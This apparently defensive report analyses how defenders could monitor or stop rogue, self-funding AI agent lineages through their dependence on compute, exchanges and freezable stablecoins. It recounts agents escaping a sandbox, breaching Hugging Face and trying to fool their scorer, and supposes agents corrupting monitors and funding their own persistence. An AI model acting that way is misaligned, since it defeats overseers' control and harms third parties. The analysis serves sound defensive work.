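# Residual choke points against decentralized rogue AI lineages

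## What a self-custodied AI lineage is and what it still depends on

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as reading web pages, writing and running code, sending messages and sometimes paying for things. A rogue AI lineage is a series of these agents that runs outside any human's control, with earlier agents starting later ones. A defender who shuts down one agent achieves little if others are running elsewhere, because any of them can start a replacement.

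People mostly stop agents today by closing accounts. A cloud company ends a server rental, a model provider cancels an API key (the secret string a program sends when it calls a model over the internet), or a bank blocks a card. These are revocable resources, which a third party can take back at will. An agent can avoid this through self-custody, which means holding its own cryptographic keys, machines or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so that no provider can withdraw them by closing an account. Self-custody comes in degrees. For example, an agent can hold its own money while renting everything else.

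A self-custodied lineage's machines still need power, a network connection and eventually spare parts, and someone has to pay for these in money the sellers accept. A residual choke point is a dependency that remains after self-custody and that outsiders can use to observe or interrupt the lineage.

### Where the model runs

A lot depends on whose computer holds the model. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol on its own servers, in an environment its engineers had tried to seal off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, starting on July 8, agents got out through a flaw in an internal software-package service, found other people's login credentials exposed on the web, and used them to get into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems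 between July 11 and 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and took its first containment measures the next day.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes an attack whose scale surprised even its investigators. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to message one another, and some 700 of them joined the attack. Most of those 700 were looking for information about the automated scorer of their test so that they could fool it. Cotra took part in the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations.

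These agents were rogue in the plain sense, but they weren't a self-custodied lineage. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out that they had no income or funds and bought no computing power. They took some by running code on Hugging Face's servers, but somebody else was paying for every machine they used. The newsletter Hyperdimensional adds that they neither copied their weights nor looked for replacement hardware. As a last resort, someone at OpenAI could have unplugged the right machines.

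Cotra worries about a worse version of this case, in which agents set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company and corrupt the monitoring meant to find them, while the company keeps supplying the compute. In late August 2026, Cotra thought frontier agents would likely be capable of this within six months. Cutting off money or electricity from outside would work poorly because the company pays the bills, so the defence has to come from the company's own security.

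An agent can also run outside the developer's systems and pay for each call to a model. Its program and memory sit on a cheap server, and it sends every step of reasoning over the internet to a model on a provider's hardware. The LessWrong post *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* gives the example of an engineer who builds a coding agent on Anthropic's Claude Code, gives it $50 and a crypto wallet, and leaves it to run on its own. The agent earns $40 building a web page and now has $90, minus whatever it spent on tokens, the chunks of text by which providers bill. Anthropic can still end the agent by cancelling its access.

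That control no longer works once the agent runs an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. An agent that rents machines to run the model can still lose them if the cloud provider closes its account, but an agent with its own machines has no such account to close. Agents can run a closed model like OpenAI's this way only if somebody, possibly the agents themselves, steals the weights.

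The distinction between buying access to a model and running open weights is blurry, because some companies sell access to open-weight models for cryptocurrency, without requiring an account. An agent that buys from one of these companies depends on a provider, but it loses little if that provider cuts it off, because another seller can offer the same model.

### Keys, coins and rented machines

Self-custody of money relies on cryptography. A private key is a long secret number that lets anyone who knows it sign payments from a particular address on a blockchain, a cryptocurrency's shared public ledger. A wallet is the software that holds such keys. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) stresses that controlling the funds requires only the key, not a verified identity, and adds that nobody can disable a wallet at the protocol level, meaning through the rules that all the computers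 in the network follow.

Wallets for agents are now an ordinary commercial product. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched one in February 2026, and PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* reports that users can cap how much the agent spends in a session. Hu and Fangting's *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes a more radical arrangement, in which the agent can generate a key inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor, and no one else can extract it, not even the agent's deployer.

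Most bills are in dollars or euros, and the price of an ordinary cryptocurrency swings a lot. A stablecoin is a crypto token pegged to a currency, which makes it much more convenient for paying rent. Usually a company issues it and can freeze it, even in a wallet that nobody can disable.

A permissionless compute market rents out many owners' machines for cryptocurrency without checking who the customer is. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) defines permissionless compute as computation that anyone can buy without an account or the consent of a company or jurisdiction. It names Venice.ai, which sells access to open-weight models this way, and concludes that an agent can already buy its own inference (running a model to get answers). The customer needs no permission to buy, but the machine is still in somebody's building, and that person can switch it off.

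### The economics of a self-sovereign agent

Qu and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley, combined these ideas in April 2026. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains itself by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. Such an agent has four properties. Operational independence means it works without real-time human oversight. Resource autonomy means it can get and spend enough money and compute to keep going without a fixed human sponsor. Persistence means it can move, copy or restart itself across different infrastructures, so that no single actor can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means it can change its strategies and tools when conditions change.

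Being self-sovereign and being rogue are separate properties. Hyperdimensional expects some self-sovereign agents to do lawful work for pay, and argues that banning all self-sovereign agents would push the lawful ones towards crime. The agents of July 2026 were rogue but not self-sovereign.

Qu and colleagues arrange the road there in four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What stops it |
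|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Acts over many steps with a sponsor's accounts, compute and payment methods | The sponsor ends the process or revokes the credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Holds and spends its own funds, with income that covers its costs | The host shuts down the machine or account it runs on |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Starts copies on new machines and hands over keys, policies and memory | Defenders disable copies faster than new ones appear |
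| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also rewrites and tests its own tactics, tools and code | No single administrator can |

A level 2 agent runs in only one place, so it can be shut down no matter how much money it has. Agents at level 3 and above can replicate, so stopping them means stopping the whole lineage.

The step from level 1 to level 2 is a matter of bookkeeping. Over some period, say a week, expected revenue has to cover operating cost:

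E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is expected revenue, and C_inf is the cost of inference. C_tool covers external tools and paid interfaces, C_cloud covers server and storage rental, and C_tx covers fees on cryptocurrency payments. C_retry is the money wasted on failed attempts, which is easy to underestimate.

Qu and colleagues cite two figures that can be used to illustrate an agent's profit margin. One agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The AI company MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model costs roughly a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. These figures describe different systems, so combining them is only an illustration, but an agent with that income and that cost, running around the clock, would spend $168 a week on inference and have $32 left for everything else. If it had to redo a fifth of its work, it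 would spend another $34 and lose money.

To gauge how close agents are to meeting this condition reliably, Qu and colleagues cite the 2025 Remote Labor Index, in which a leading agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects from start to finish. That figure is a year old and is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. They also observe that an agent only needs to be profitable in one narrow line of work, or intermittently. Inference is getting cheaper, so it's safer to assume that the condition gets easier to meet every year.

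Running out of money doesn't necessarily end a lineage. Hu and Fangting describe an agent on a blockchain that stops when its wallet can't pay for the next transaction and resumes as soon as anyone adds funds, even decades later. An agent on a rented server is more fragile, since the hosting provider may wipe the disk once the bill is overdue. A defender who drains a lineage's money may therefore only suspend it, as long as its weights, memory and keys survive somewhere.

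The formula best fits an agent that rents its compute. For an agent running open weights on its own hardware, most of the inference and cloud terms are replaced by the price of the machines, spread over their working life, plus electricity and a network connection. The formula also counts all revenue as spendable, but income can't cover an agent's costs if no supplier of compute will accept it. An agent has no legal identity to open a bank account with, so Qu and colleagues expect it to rely on sellers who take digital or cryptocurrency payments.

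Qu and colleagues describe three ways to manage money when an agent copies itself. Each copy may have its own wallet, all copies may share one that the developer set up, or each may keep a private wallet and pay the developer part of its surplus. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers want the income. This helps defenders somewhat, since anyone who can withdraw funds from a shared wallet can cut off money to every copy at once.

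### What account closures select for

Suppose a lineage has 100 copies. Sixty call a model through a provider, thirty run open weights on rented servers, and ten run open weights on machines in their own custody. (All the numbers here are assumptions.) Companies carry out a sweep that catches 90% of the copies that rely on a provider, half of those on rented servers, and none of the self-custodied ones. That leaves six, fifteen and ten. A second sweep with the same success rates leaves about 18 copies, ten of them self-custodied, so the self-custodied share has risen from 10% to 55%.

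In this example, each round of closures favours the copies that rely least on revocable resources, without anyone planning it. This happens as long as copies differ in their set-up, new copies inherit the set-up of the copy that started them, and closures hit some set-ups harder than others. A level 4 agent could speed this up by tracking its bans and deliberately changing its methods. Qu and colleagues think agent developers also have an incentive to reduce this reliance, since account suspensions and policy changes are among the main risks to an agent's earnings.

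The best objection to this argument is that 82 of the 100 copies are gone. Self-custodied copies also spread slowly. A copy can rent a server in minutes, whereas a new machine needs a seller, a building and a person to plug it in. If the self-custodied copies break down faster than they multiply, the lineage will die out after the closures. Qu and colleagues write that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence", which is probably right, but prevalence is a large part of the concern. None of this is a reason to leave accounts open. The copies that remain after the closures still need some other treatment.

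Any response to a self-custodied AI lineage fairly clearly has to target the needs it still has, which are physical, financial and human. Closing an account withdraws a permission, and cryptography and published weights are good substitutes for permissions, but they can't replace working chips or electricity. Hyperdimensional points out that large language models are nearly unique among software in costing a significant amount to run, and calls the need for compute, and so for energy and money, the only limit on replication that is intrinsic to AI. Some tasks also require a person to act in the physical world, and Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform on which agents can already hire people to do them.

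Conway, a platform that the developer Sigil Wen launched in February 2026, shows how self-custody shifts an agent's dependence from a human operator to its own funds and a hosting service. Its agents hold crypto wallets and pay their own bills in stablecoins. Sigil's introductory file for the project defines an "automaton" as a self-replicating agent that needs no human operator, and adds, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." In the same file, Sigil reports having bought more servers for Conway Cloud, the service that runs these agents.

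A bank can't stop a Conway agent by blocking a card, but Sigil Wen can stop it by switching off a server, and so can whoever supplies Wen's servers with power and network access. If the agent saved up and moved to a machine of its own, Wen could no longer stop it this way, but the new building's power company and internet provider could. The agent always needs a powered, connected machine, and each move changes who can take it away. Server costs are also substantial. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), based on an interview with Wen, reports that thousands of agents were running on the platform and draining $1,000 in server credits within minutes.

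### Self-funding agents as of December 2026

Spore.fun, which launched in 2024, probably comes closest to a complete self-custodied lineage. Its agents run inside trusted execution environments, hold their own wallets and social-media accounts, issue crypto tokens to pay for their upkeep, and breed successor agents. According to Hu and Fangting, a study of the system documented both survival and extinction under market pressure, with descendants that came to behave differently from one another. This is the closest thing to evidence for the selection argument, although the pressure came from markets rather than account closures. The system's main weakness was income. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this kind depend on a single source, usually issuing joke cryptocurrencies known as meme coins, and one change in a platform's policy can end that.

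A larger experiment is under way on iLands, a platform where agents have to pay for their own compute. *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för "överlevnad"*, in Dagens PS, reports that the company counted more than 89,000 agents in early October 2026, and that in September 173 had gone dormant after running out of money. These counts don't show how many of the others covered their costs, but individual stories suggest that agents struggle to earn money. An agent named Wren offered a local newspaper on Long Island a 700-word article for $75. On September 29, its log showed enough resources for five more days and no earnings. Another agent, Yun, had spent two weeks trying to make its first $20.

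Some agents do find customers. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, Bronsdon (2026) describes hiring an iLands agent after a philosopher at Google DeepMind shared its request for paid work. But the seller's novelty surely appealed as much as the text did, and novelty won't bring in enough income to support 89,000 agents.

The most recent case is a claim on X. On November 22 a developer who posts as Vechen described telling several frontier models that their owner had died. As OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* retells it, one of them, Gemini 4 Neon, checked the bank balance and the expiry date of the AI subscription. It then opened a crypto wallet, put about 40 sub-agents to work and won around $5 in online contests for AIs within 30 hours. At MiniMax's dollar an hour, a single agent would have cost $30 over that time. Vechen had also written the software that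 let the model schedule its own work, and the model itself belonged to Google, which could have withdrawn it. (In October an OpenAI research model took some Ethereum tokens to finish a coding task, but these were test tokens, going by Dent (2026), in *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, so it wasn't funding itself.)

Payment data also suggest that a large population of self-funding AI agents is unlikely on x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services without a human approving each purchase. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted 18.3 million x402 payments in August, but the payments made by AI agents totalled about the price of a used car. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, also finds that most of the protocol's volume doesn't come from agents. These counts cover one payment route and can miss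 agents that nobody recognises as such.

It is unclear how long this will last. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report in November 2026 that distinguishes the "persistent" agents of the summer from "sovereign" ones, which would obtain compute, replicate and resist shutdown. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, Hayum grants that agents were still limited when Conway launched but finds that they have become considerably more capable since. ITWeb goes further, claiming that closing the remaining gap would take four purchasing decisions and no more research. That seems too hasty given how little these agents earn, but a lineage may not have to support itself from the start. Hyperdimensional describes meeting people, some of them well-resourced, who say they intend to release self-sovereign agents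 deliberately. A backer like that could give a lineage enough money at the start to cover years of rent. Defenders couldn't wait for it to run out of money and would have to target the things it buys.

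## How to judge whether a dependency can be used to stop a lineage

A lineage buys many things, and most of them make poor targets. Its machines need electricity, for example, but cutting the power would also affect everyone else in the building. Six tests help identify the useful dependencies: necessity, concentration of suppliers, visibility, selectivity, the time and cost of switching away, and collateral damage. A dependency that badly fails one test can be useless even if it passes the other five.

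### The six tests

A dependency is necessary if the lineage stops working without it. This is easy to misjudge because a lineage needs functions more than particular products. For example, it has to pay its suppliers, but it doesn't need a bank account or any specific coin or exchange to do so. Blocking one of these payment routes matters only if the others are hard to get.

A dependency is concentrated when a few suppliers provide most of it, which leaves defenders with few companies to persuade. *Concentrating Correctly on Cybercrime Concentration* (Clayton, Moore and Christin, 2015) reviews the many papers that find a concentration somewhere in cybercrime and recommend it as a choke point. It points out that concentration often just reflects criminals being economically efficient. If everyone uses the cheapest supplier, closing it may only send them to the second cheapest. A concentrated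 dependency is therefore worth investigating, but its value as a choke point depends on how scarce the alternatives are.

Organisations differ in how much of a lineage's activity they can see. An electricity company can measure how much power a building draws without knowing what the computers inside are doing, whereas a company that sells access to a model can log the requests. An organisation that can detect a lineage often has no means of cutting it off.

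Selectivity is how well a measure affects the lineage without affecting anyone else, and collateral harm is how much it hurts the other people it does affect. A measure's selectivity doesn't determine how much collateral harm it does. An identity check on every new cloud customer is hardly selective, but it takes most people only a few minutes. Cutting the power to a single block of flats affects perhaps forty people, but it could kill a resident who depends on a ventilator.

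A lineage needs time to replace a resource that defenders close, and defenders should compare that time with how long they need to find and close the replacement. If defenders take C days to close a resource and the lineage takes R days to replace it, the lineage has the resource for C/(C + R) of the time. If defenders take a day to close each web address and the lineage takes ten minutes to set up a new one, the lineage is online more than 99% of the time. If defenders take 30 days to close a payment account and the lineage takes three weeks to open another, it can accept payments only 59% of the time, which could easily ruin a business that barely breaks even. The lineage can avoid the gap by keeping a spare account open, but it has to pay for the spare.

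### Separate scores for monitoring and cutting

Each dependency needs separate scores for monitoring and for cutting off access, mainly because mistakes do much more harm when access is cut. Suppose a hosting company has a million customers, 100 of which are copies of a lineage, and a test that flags 90% of the copies and 1% of everyone else. The test flags 90 copies and about 10,000 ordinary customers. This list is useful to an investigator because it narrows the suspects by 99%, and the innocent customers on it lose only some privacy. But if the company disconnected everyone on the list, it would cut off about 111 innocent customers for every copy.

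Some dependencies let defenders monitor a lineage or cut it off, but not both. For example, defenders can follow payments on a public blockchain but can't disable the wallet that sends them. Closing an account can also hamper monitoring, because defenders learn nothing more from it and the agents that relied on it can infer that they were found. It may be better to keep watching until defenders have found enough copies to shut them all down at once.

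### The race between copying and takedown

Qu and colleagues state the condition for a lineage to persist as a race: its spawn rate has to exceed the takedown rate. A little calculus turns this into a forecast. Let N be the number of running copies, s the number of new working copies that each existing copy starts per day, and k the share of copies that defenders disable per day. Over a short time dt, the lineage gains sN dt copies and loses kN dt, so

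dN = (s − k) N dt

Dividing by N and integrating from a starting population N0 gives

N(t) = N0 exp((s − k)t)

The population doubles every ln 2/(s − k) days if s is larger than k, and halves every ln 2/(k − s) days if s is smaller.

Suppose, for illustration, that s = 0.10 and k = 0.06. The population grows by about 4% a day and doubles in about 17 days. If defenders raise k to 0.12, the population halves every 35 days, and they must hold k there for about 345 days to reduce 1,000 copies to one. Every 17 days they wait before raising k adds about 35 days to that time.

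Defenders can also eliminate a lineage by lowering its spawn rate, s. Cutting s from 0.10 to 0.04 while the takedown rate, k, stays at 0.06 gives the same 2% daily decline as doubling k, and it requires fewer takedowns. Eliminating 1,000 copies by doubling k takes about 6,000 takedowns, because the lineage starts 5,000 more copies along the way. With the lower spawn rate, it takes about 3,000.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists emergency measures for a rogue AI, which can be sorted by whether they reduce s or raise k. Identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms mostly reduce s, because they make it harder for the AI to spread. Finding the hardware that a copy runs on and switching it off raises k. Barnett and colleagues think that tracking down copies could be very difficult or effectively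 impossible, particularly if they have spread across home computers or a network of hijacked machines. If that's right, defenders will have to put much of their effort into reducing s.

A measure can reduce s by making new copies more expensive, even if it doesn't block them outright. Google (2015) studied the supply chain behind fake Google accounts, which criminals register in bulk, and used what it learned to raise the accounts' black-market price by 30–40%. If the price of each new copy rose by that much and a lineage spent a fixed budget on copies, s in the example would fall from 0.10 to between 0.071 and 0.077. The lineage would still grow, but it would take 41 to 61 days to double instead of 17.

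Among other simplifications, the equation assumes that s and k stay the same however large the population gets. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, derive an equation of the same form for agents that break into computers to run more agents. They then let the agents collaborate, so that their chance of success rises with their number. This creates a critical population size, below which the population shrinks and above which it grows, even though no individual agent has become more capable. In one example with their illustrative inputs, a group of 16 would die out, and the population would have to pass about 463 before it could grow. If real lineages behave like this, early takedowns are far more valuable than the simple equation implies.

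Size can also help a lineage because defenders have limited staff. A team that can disable 100 copies a day achieves a k of 0.10 against 1,000 copies but only 0.02 against 5,000. If s is 0.10, the team can wipe out a population that starts below 1,000, but a larger one grows faster than the team can disable copies.

New copies may also arrive from outside. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves that the expected number of unauthorised copies can grow without limit, even when each leaves fewer than one successor on average, if a growing authorised population keeps producing them. Even a steady supply can sustain a population that would otherwise die out. If the population would otherwise shrink by 2% a day, a backer who released five copies a day could keep about 250 running indefinitely.

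The equation also unrealistically assumes that every copy is equally easy to take down, and it ignores chance. If copying and takedown happen at random at the rates above, a lineage that starts with 1,000 copies loses its last one between about day 200 and day 400 in nine cases out of ten. N counts only running copies, so even after it reaches zero, someone who has kept the weights can restart the lineage.

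### How researchers found the weak point in spam

The best precedent for this kind of analysis is *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study of junk email by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues. They looked for the stage of the spam business at which spammers had the fewest alternatives. They followed the whole sale, from the link in the email to the bank that collected the money, while most defenders at the time worked on filtering messages or shutting down websites.

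The researchers gathered about 969 million web links from spam between August and October 2010. Their software visited the advertised sites and grouped those that sold medicines, imitation luxury goods or pirated software. They found just 45 affiliate programs behind tens of thousands of web addresses. These programs are businesses that run the shops and pay spammers a commission on each sale. The researchers then attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, of which 76 were authorised and 56 settled, meaning that the money moved. The company that issued the cards gave them the transaction records, which identified the seller's bank.

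| Resource | Concentration | Alternatives | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names | One registrar (a company that sells web addresses) had almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains | About 900 accredited registrars | Often under $1 per name in bulk |
| Hosting | One provider had over 10% of the web servers | Thousands of providers and millions of hijacked machines | On demand, from about $30 a month for hosts that ignore complaints |
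| Banks | Three banks served over 95% of the spam-advertised goods | Thousands of banks, but few that knowingly accepted such business | Days or weeks, plus set-up fees and money held back as security |

A concentrated dependency is a useful target only if it is also hard to replace. Spammers could move from even a domain registrar with 40% of the market to another one quickly and for almost nothing. Banks were more concentrated and much harder to replace. All 76 authorised purchases went through only 13 banks, and Levchenko and colleagues couldn't find even a middleman who would set up a working card-payment account in under five days.

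The 95% figure is a share of spam advertising, not of revenue, and it rests on the assumption that a program used the same bank for all its sites. The test purchases supported this assumption, with two small exceptions. Another four months of purchases gave better evidence that banks were scarce. Many programs changed banks during that time, but nearly all moved to banks already on the list, and only one new bank appeared.

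Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card-issuing banks refuse certain kinds of online payment to the banks on the list. A few test purchases would keep the list up to date. Spammers usually switch faster than defenders can react, but here defenders could add a bank to the list faster than spammers could find a new one.

### What happened when card networks acted

Closing the bottleneck was untested until 2011, when Visa tightened its rules for banks that served online pharmacies and sellers of counterfeits, and brand owners began reporting offenders in an organised way. A brand owner would buy a counterfeit of its own product and send the evidence to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and threatened it with fines. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), written by a group that included several of the *Click Trajectories* researchers, measured the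 results by tracking 40 affiliate programs over two years, 25 for medicines and 15 for software. The group attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, through 30 banks. It also obtained details of roughly 170 complaints.

The complaints closed all but a handful of the reported accounts within 30 days, but the programs often switched banks and kept selling. McCoy and colleagues compared 48 accounts that had received complaints with 185 that fell out of use without one. The program's next successful payment went through a different bank in 69% of the cases with a complaint, compared with 45% of the cases without one. The share of cases in which the researchers could never buy from the program again was only slightly higher after a complaint, at 21% compared with 18%.

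Most complaints displaced the programs without stopping them. Moving was still expensive, because banks hold back part of a risky merchant's revenue for months. McCoy and colleagues estimate that a program that left its bank could forfeit more than $1 million.

Pirated software did far worse than medicines. Purchases stopped for good after 38% of complaints, though the sample was small (six of 16 accounts). From November 2011, one large software maker targeted every program selling its products and reported each new account as it appeared, so a bank that took on one of these sellers could expect trouble almost immediately. A participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the trade's name for pirated software), and a week later another post reported that all the programs had closed.

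The effect of enforcement is hard to isolate because a Latvian bank that many of these sellers used collapsed at about the same time, for unrelated reasons. Two programs also avoided enforcement by dropping the complaining company's software, which left the company with no grounds to object. Still, the contrast with medicines, where enforcement was patchier, supports McCoy and colleagues' conclusion that payment intervention works best when defenders know about all the programs and keep pursuing each one.

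The crackdown also made the sellers harder to monitor. To screen out test buyers, pharmacies phoned new customers and asked for photo identification or prescriptions. Some shops also refused cards from particular banks, so the researchers needed to work with several card issuers. In 2010, sellers labelled close to 90% of their pharmaceutical sales correctly in the card system. By the last two months of the study, about 70% carried a false label, such as cosmetics or groceries. The screening also hurt the sellers. One affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders went through after a program began asking for photo identification.

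In *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, Park (2016) later studied services that knock websites offline for a fee and similarly found that action against their payment systems limited the operators and made it riskier for them to accept money.

### Where the comparison with AI lineages holds

Defenders can trace payments as the spam researchers did, by buying from agents that sell their work, hiring them for small jobs and recording where the money goes. Lineages are likely to share suppliers, because few companies sell computing power for cryptocurrency without asking who the customer is. An agent that earns little more than it spends is vulnerable to anything that interrupts its income or forces it to leave money behind.

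The finding about banks applies much less well to lineages. Spammers sold to ordinary Western consumers, who paid by card, and only Visa and Mastercard reached enough of them. Some programs that lost their card accounts tried PayPal and Bitcoin, but by all accounts this failed, apparently because customers wouldn't switch. A lineage needs only a few customers who will pay in cryptocurrency and a few suppliers who will accept it, so it can trade without involving a card network. The nearest equivalent to a card network's power may be a stablecoin issuer's ability to freeze its coins.

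Spammers also had to advertise, so researchers could collect 969 million links. An agent that writes blog posts or code for a few clients leaves a much smaller trail, and its clients may not know they are dealing with an AI. Brand owners had a commercial reason to look for spammers and a legal right to complain about them, but a lineage that does honest work and pays its bills may not give anyone a similar reason to look for it.

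People sell counterfeit pills for the money, so they give up when the money stops. A lineage may have a backer who doesn't care about profit, or a goal that requires only survival. It can also replace its losses by copying itself, whereas somebody had to build a new affiliate program when one closed. Suppose one round of account closures disabled 21% of a lineage's copies, a figure borrowed from the share of complaints after which purchases stopped for good. At the 4% daily growth in the earlier example, the remaining copies would make up the loss in about six days.

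## Money: exchanges, cash-out brokers and stablecoins that can be frozen

A lineage that earns and spends only cryptocurrency still depends on ordinary money, because the company that supplies its electricity almost certainly won't accept coins. Somebody has to exchange the coins for ordinary money, and defenders can act at that point. If the lineage uses stablecoins, defenders can also ask the issuer to freeze its balance.

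### From an agent's earnings to a power bill

Suppose an agent earns $200 a week in a stablecoin from its clients and sends $168 of it to a hosting company that rents it a machine, the same figures as in the earlier illustration of an agent's profit margin. If the host has 1,000 such customers, every four weeks it sends their $672,000 to an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money. The exchange pays dollars into the host's bank account, which the host uses to pay its power bill.

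The exchange in this example is the off-ramp, which converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money. (An on-ramp does the reverse.) The agent never deals with the exchange, but the host converts the agent's money there under the host's name, as 0.1% of a much larger sum. Paying a supplier in cryptocurrency therefore leaves the supplier to convert it. The host could pass that task on to its staff by paying them in stablecoins. No one would need an off-ramp only if everyone in the chain, including the power company, were willing to keep the coins.

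A lineage's costs differ in how easily it can pass the conversion on to somebody else.

| Cost | Can the lineage pay in cryptocurrency? | Who has to convert it |
|---|---|---|
| Fees on blockchain payments | Yes, and usually in no other way | The people who run the blockchain's computers |
| Access to a model | Yes, with some sellers | The seller |
| Rented servers | Yes, with some hosts | The host |
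| Data and small online services | Yes, with some sellers | The seller |
| Chips and spare parts | With some dealers | The dealer, or the lineage |
| Human labour | If the worker agrees | The worker |
| Electricity, internet and rent for its own machines | Rarely | The lineage, or a person acting for it |

Qu and colleagues name two sellers of model access, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, that already take cryptocurrency. An agent that rents its machines can leave its host to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, but an agent with its own machines has to pay the power company itself. For that it would need either an exchange account, which it can't open without a legal identity, or a money mule, a person who lends it a bank account. So an agent that takes custody of its machines to escape its host becomes more dependent on ordinary money.

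Payment protocols for software make the other entries in the table easier to use. The x402 protocol, for example, lets a program pay a website in stablecoins without anyone opening an account. It is named after 402, the web's standard response code for "Payment Required". When a program requests something, the site returns the code, a price and an address to pay. The program signs a payment and repeats its request with the signature attached. The site, or a company working for it, checks the payment, submits it to the blockchain and sends back what the program requested.

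A consortium of payment companies has introduced a second protocol, AP2, which also covers stablecoins. It relies on signed records of what a human user has authorised, so it would suit a rogue agent less well.

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) find in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that cryptocurrency still lacks significant traction in payments generally. They think payments by agents are promising because the fees are low and the system doesn't assume a human owner. The second advantage worries defenders, but the x402 payment protocol only changes how a program places an order, and the stablecoin issuer can still freeze the money.

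### What exchanges have to check

Governments regulate the services that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money because they have little control over a blockchain itself. In the United States, an exchange has to register with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime office, identify its customers and report suspicious transactions. Allen and colleagues point to FinCEN guidance from 2013 that distinguishes "exchangers" and "administrators" of virtual currency, which count as money transmitters, from "users", who don't. Someone who spends their own coins is a user. A hosting company that accepts coins for its own service is normally a user too, so these rules don't require it to identify its customers.

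Most countries follow standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body. Its "travel rule" requires exchanges to pass on the names of the sender and recipient with transfers above $1,000 or €1,000. The US threshold is $3,000, and the EU has none for transfers between crypto companies. Since December 2024, EU exchanges have also had to check that a customer controls a self-held wallet when moving more than €1,000 between it and the customer's account.

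The EU also licenses crypto companies under a law called MiCA, whose last transition period ended on July 1, 2026. From July 2027, another regulation will ban EU exchanges from keeping anonymous accounts or handling coins designed to hide transactions.

These rules apply to companies that stand between the payer and the recipient. When one self-held wallet pays another directly, no such company is involved, and the FATF standard requires no one to identify either party. In the example above, both the agent's earnings and its rent move this way. The exchange may ask the host where its $672,000 came from, but the host can truthfully say it came from customers.

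*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) says control is sometimes possible at ramps, which convert between cryptocurrency and ordinary money, and at custodial wallets, where a company holds the keys for its customers. It adds that some exchanges enforce identity checks poorly or operate from countries that don't require them.

The exchanges where a lineage's suppliers cash out are probably more useful to defenders than any the lineage uses itself. A lineage can create new wallets in seconds for free. Companies that sell computing power for coins are much scarcer, and they advertise and have to convert large sums every month. An exchange could refuse to serve such a company unless the company checked its own customers. This would resemble the pressure on banks that hurt sellers of pirated software and have the same weakness, since the company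 could move to a laxer exchange.

### What a public ledger reveals

A blockchain publicly records the sender's address, the recipient's address, the amount and the time of every transfer. Investigators can follow money from one address to the next until it reaches an exchange, which knows its customer's name and may have to disclose it to the authorities. Tracing payments from a lineage's wallet can lead them to its hosts and other suppliers.

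In *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) traced the $4.05 billion that had left Ethereum addresses frozen by the issuers of the two largest stablecoins between November 2017 and August 2025. They looked up each recipient in several databases of known addresses, but about 88% of the money had gone to addresses they couldn't place in any useful category. Of the remaining $477 million, 65% had gone to exchanges that comply with the rules. Services that hide the origin of money had received less than 1% of the total.

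Exchanges are the main identified route for cashing out, even for people with a strong reason to avoid them. Wu and colleagues conclude that these people care more about selling easily than about anonymity. But most of the traced funds go to unidentified recipients. Police with legal powers and better databases could identify more of them, though probably not quickly.

Marino and Juels note that the ledger may not reveal whether a human or an AI controls an address. Software can help pick out suspicious patterns, and *StableAML* (2026) describes a dataset of stablecoin transfers for training programs that detect money laundering. But these programs may be of little use against an agent that earns its money honestly and spends it on rent, because its payments look like those of any small business.

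### How an issuer freezes a stablecoin

A stablecoin is a program on a blockchain that records how many tokens each address holds, and its issuer can freeze the tokens at an address. A freeze typically starts when investigators trace money to an address and send the issuer a request. At Tether, whose USDT is the largest stablecoin, more than one person must then approve the freeze, each with a separate key. After the last approval, the program blacklists the address and rejects transfers of USDT from it. The address can still receive USDT (*CeFi vs. DeFi*, 2021), so an agent would keep losing income if its clients kept paying into it.

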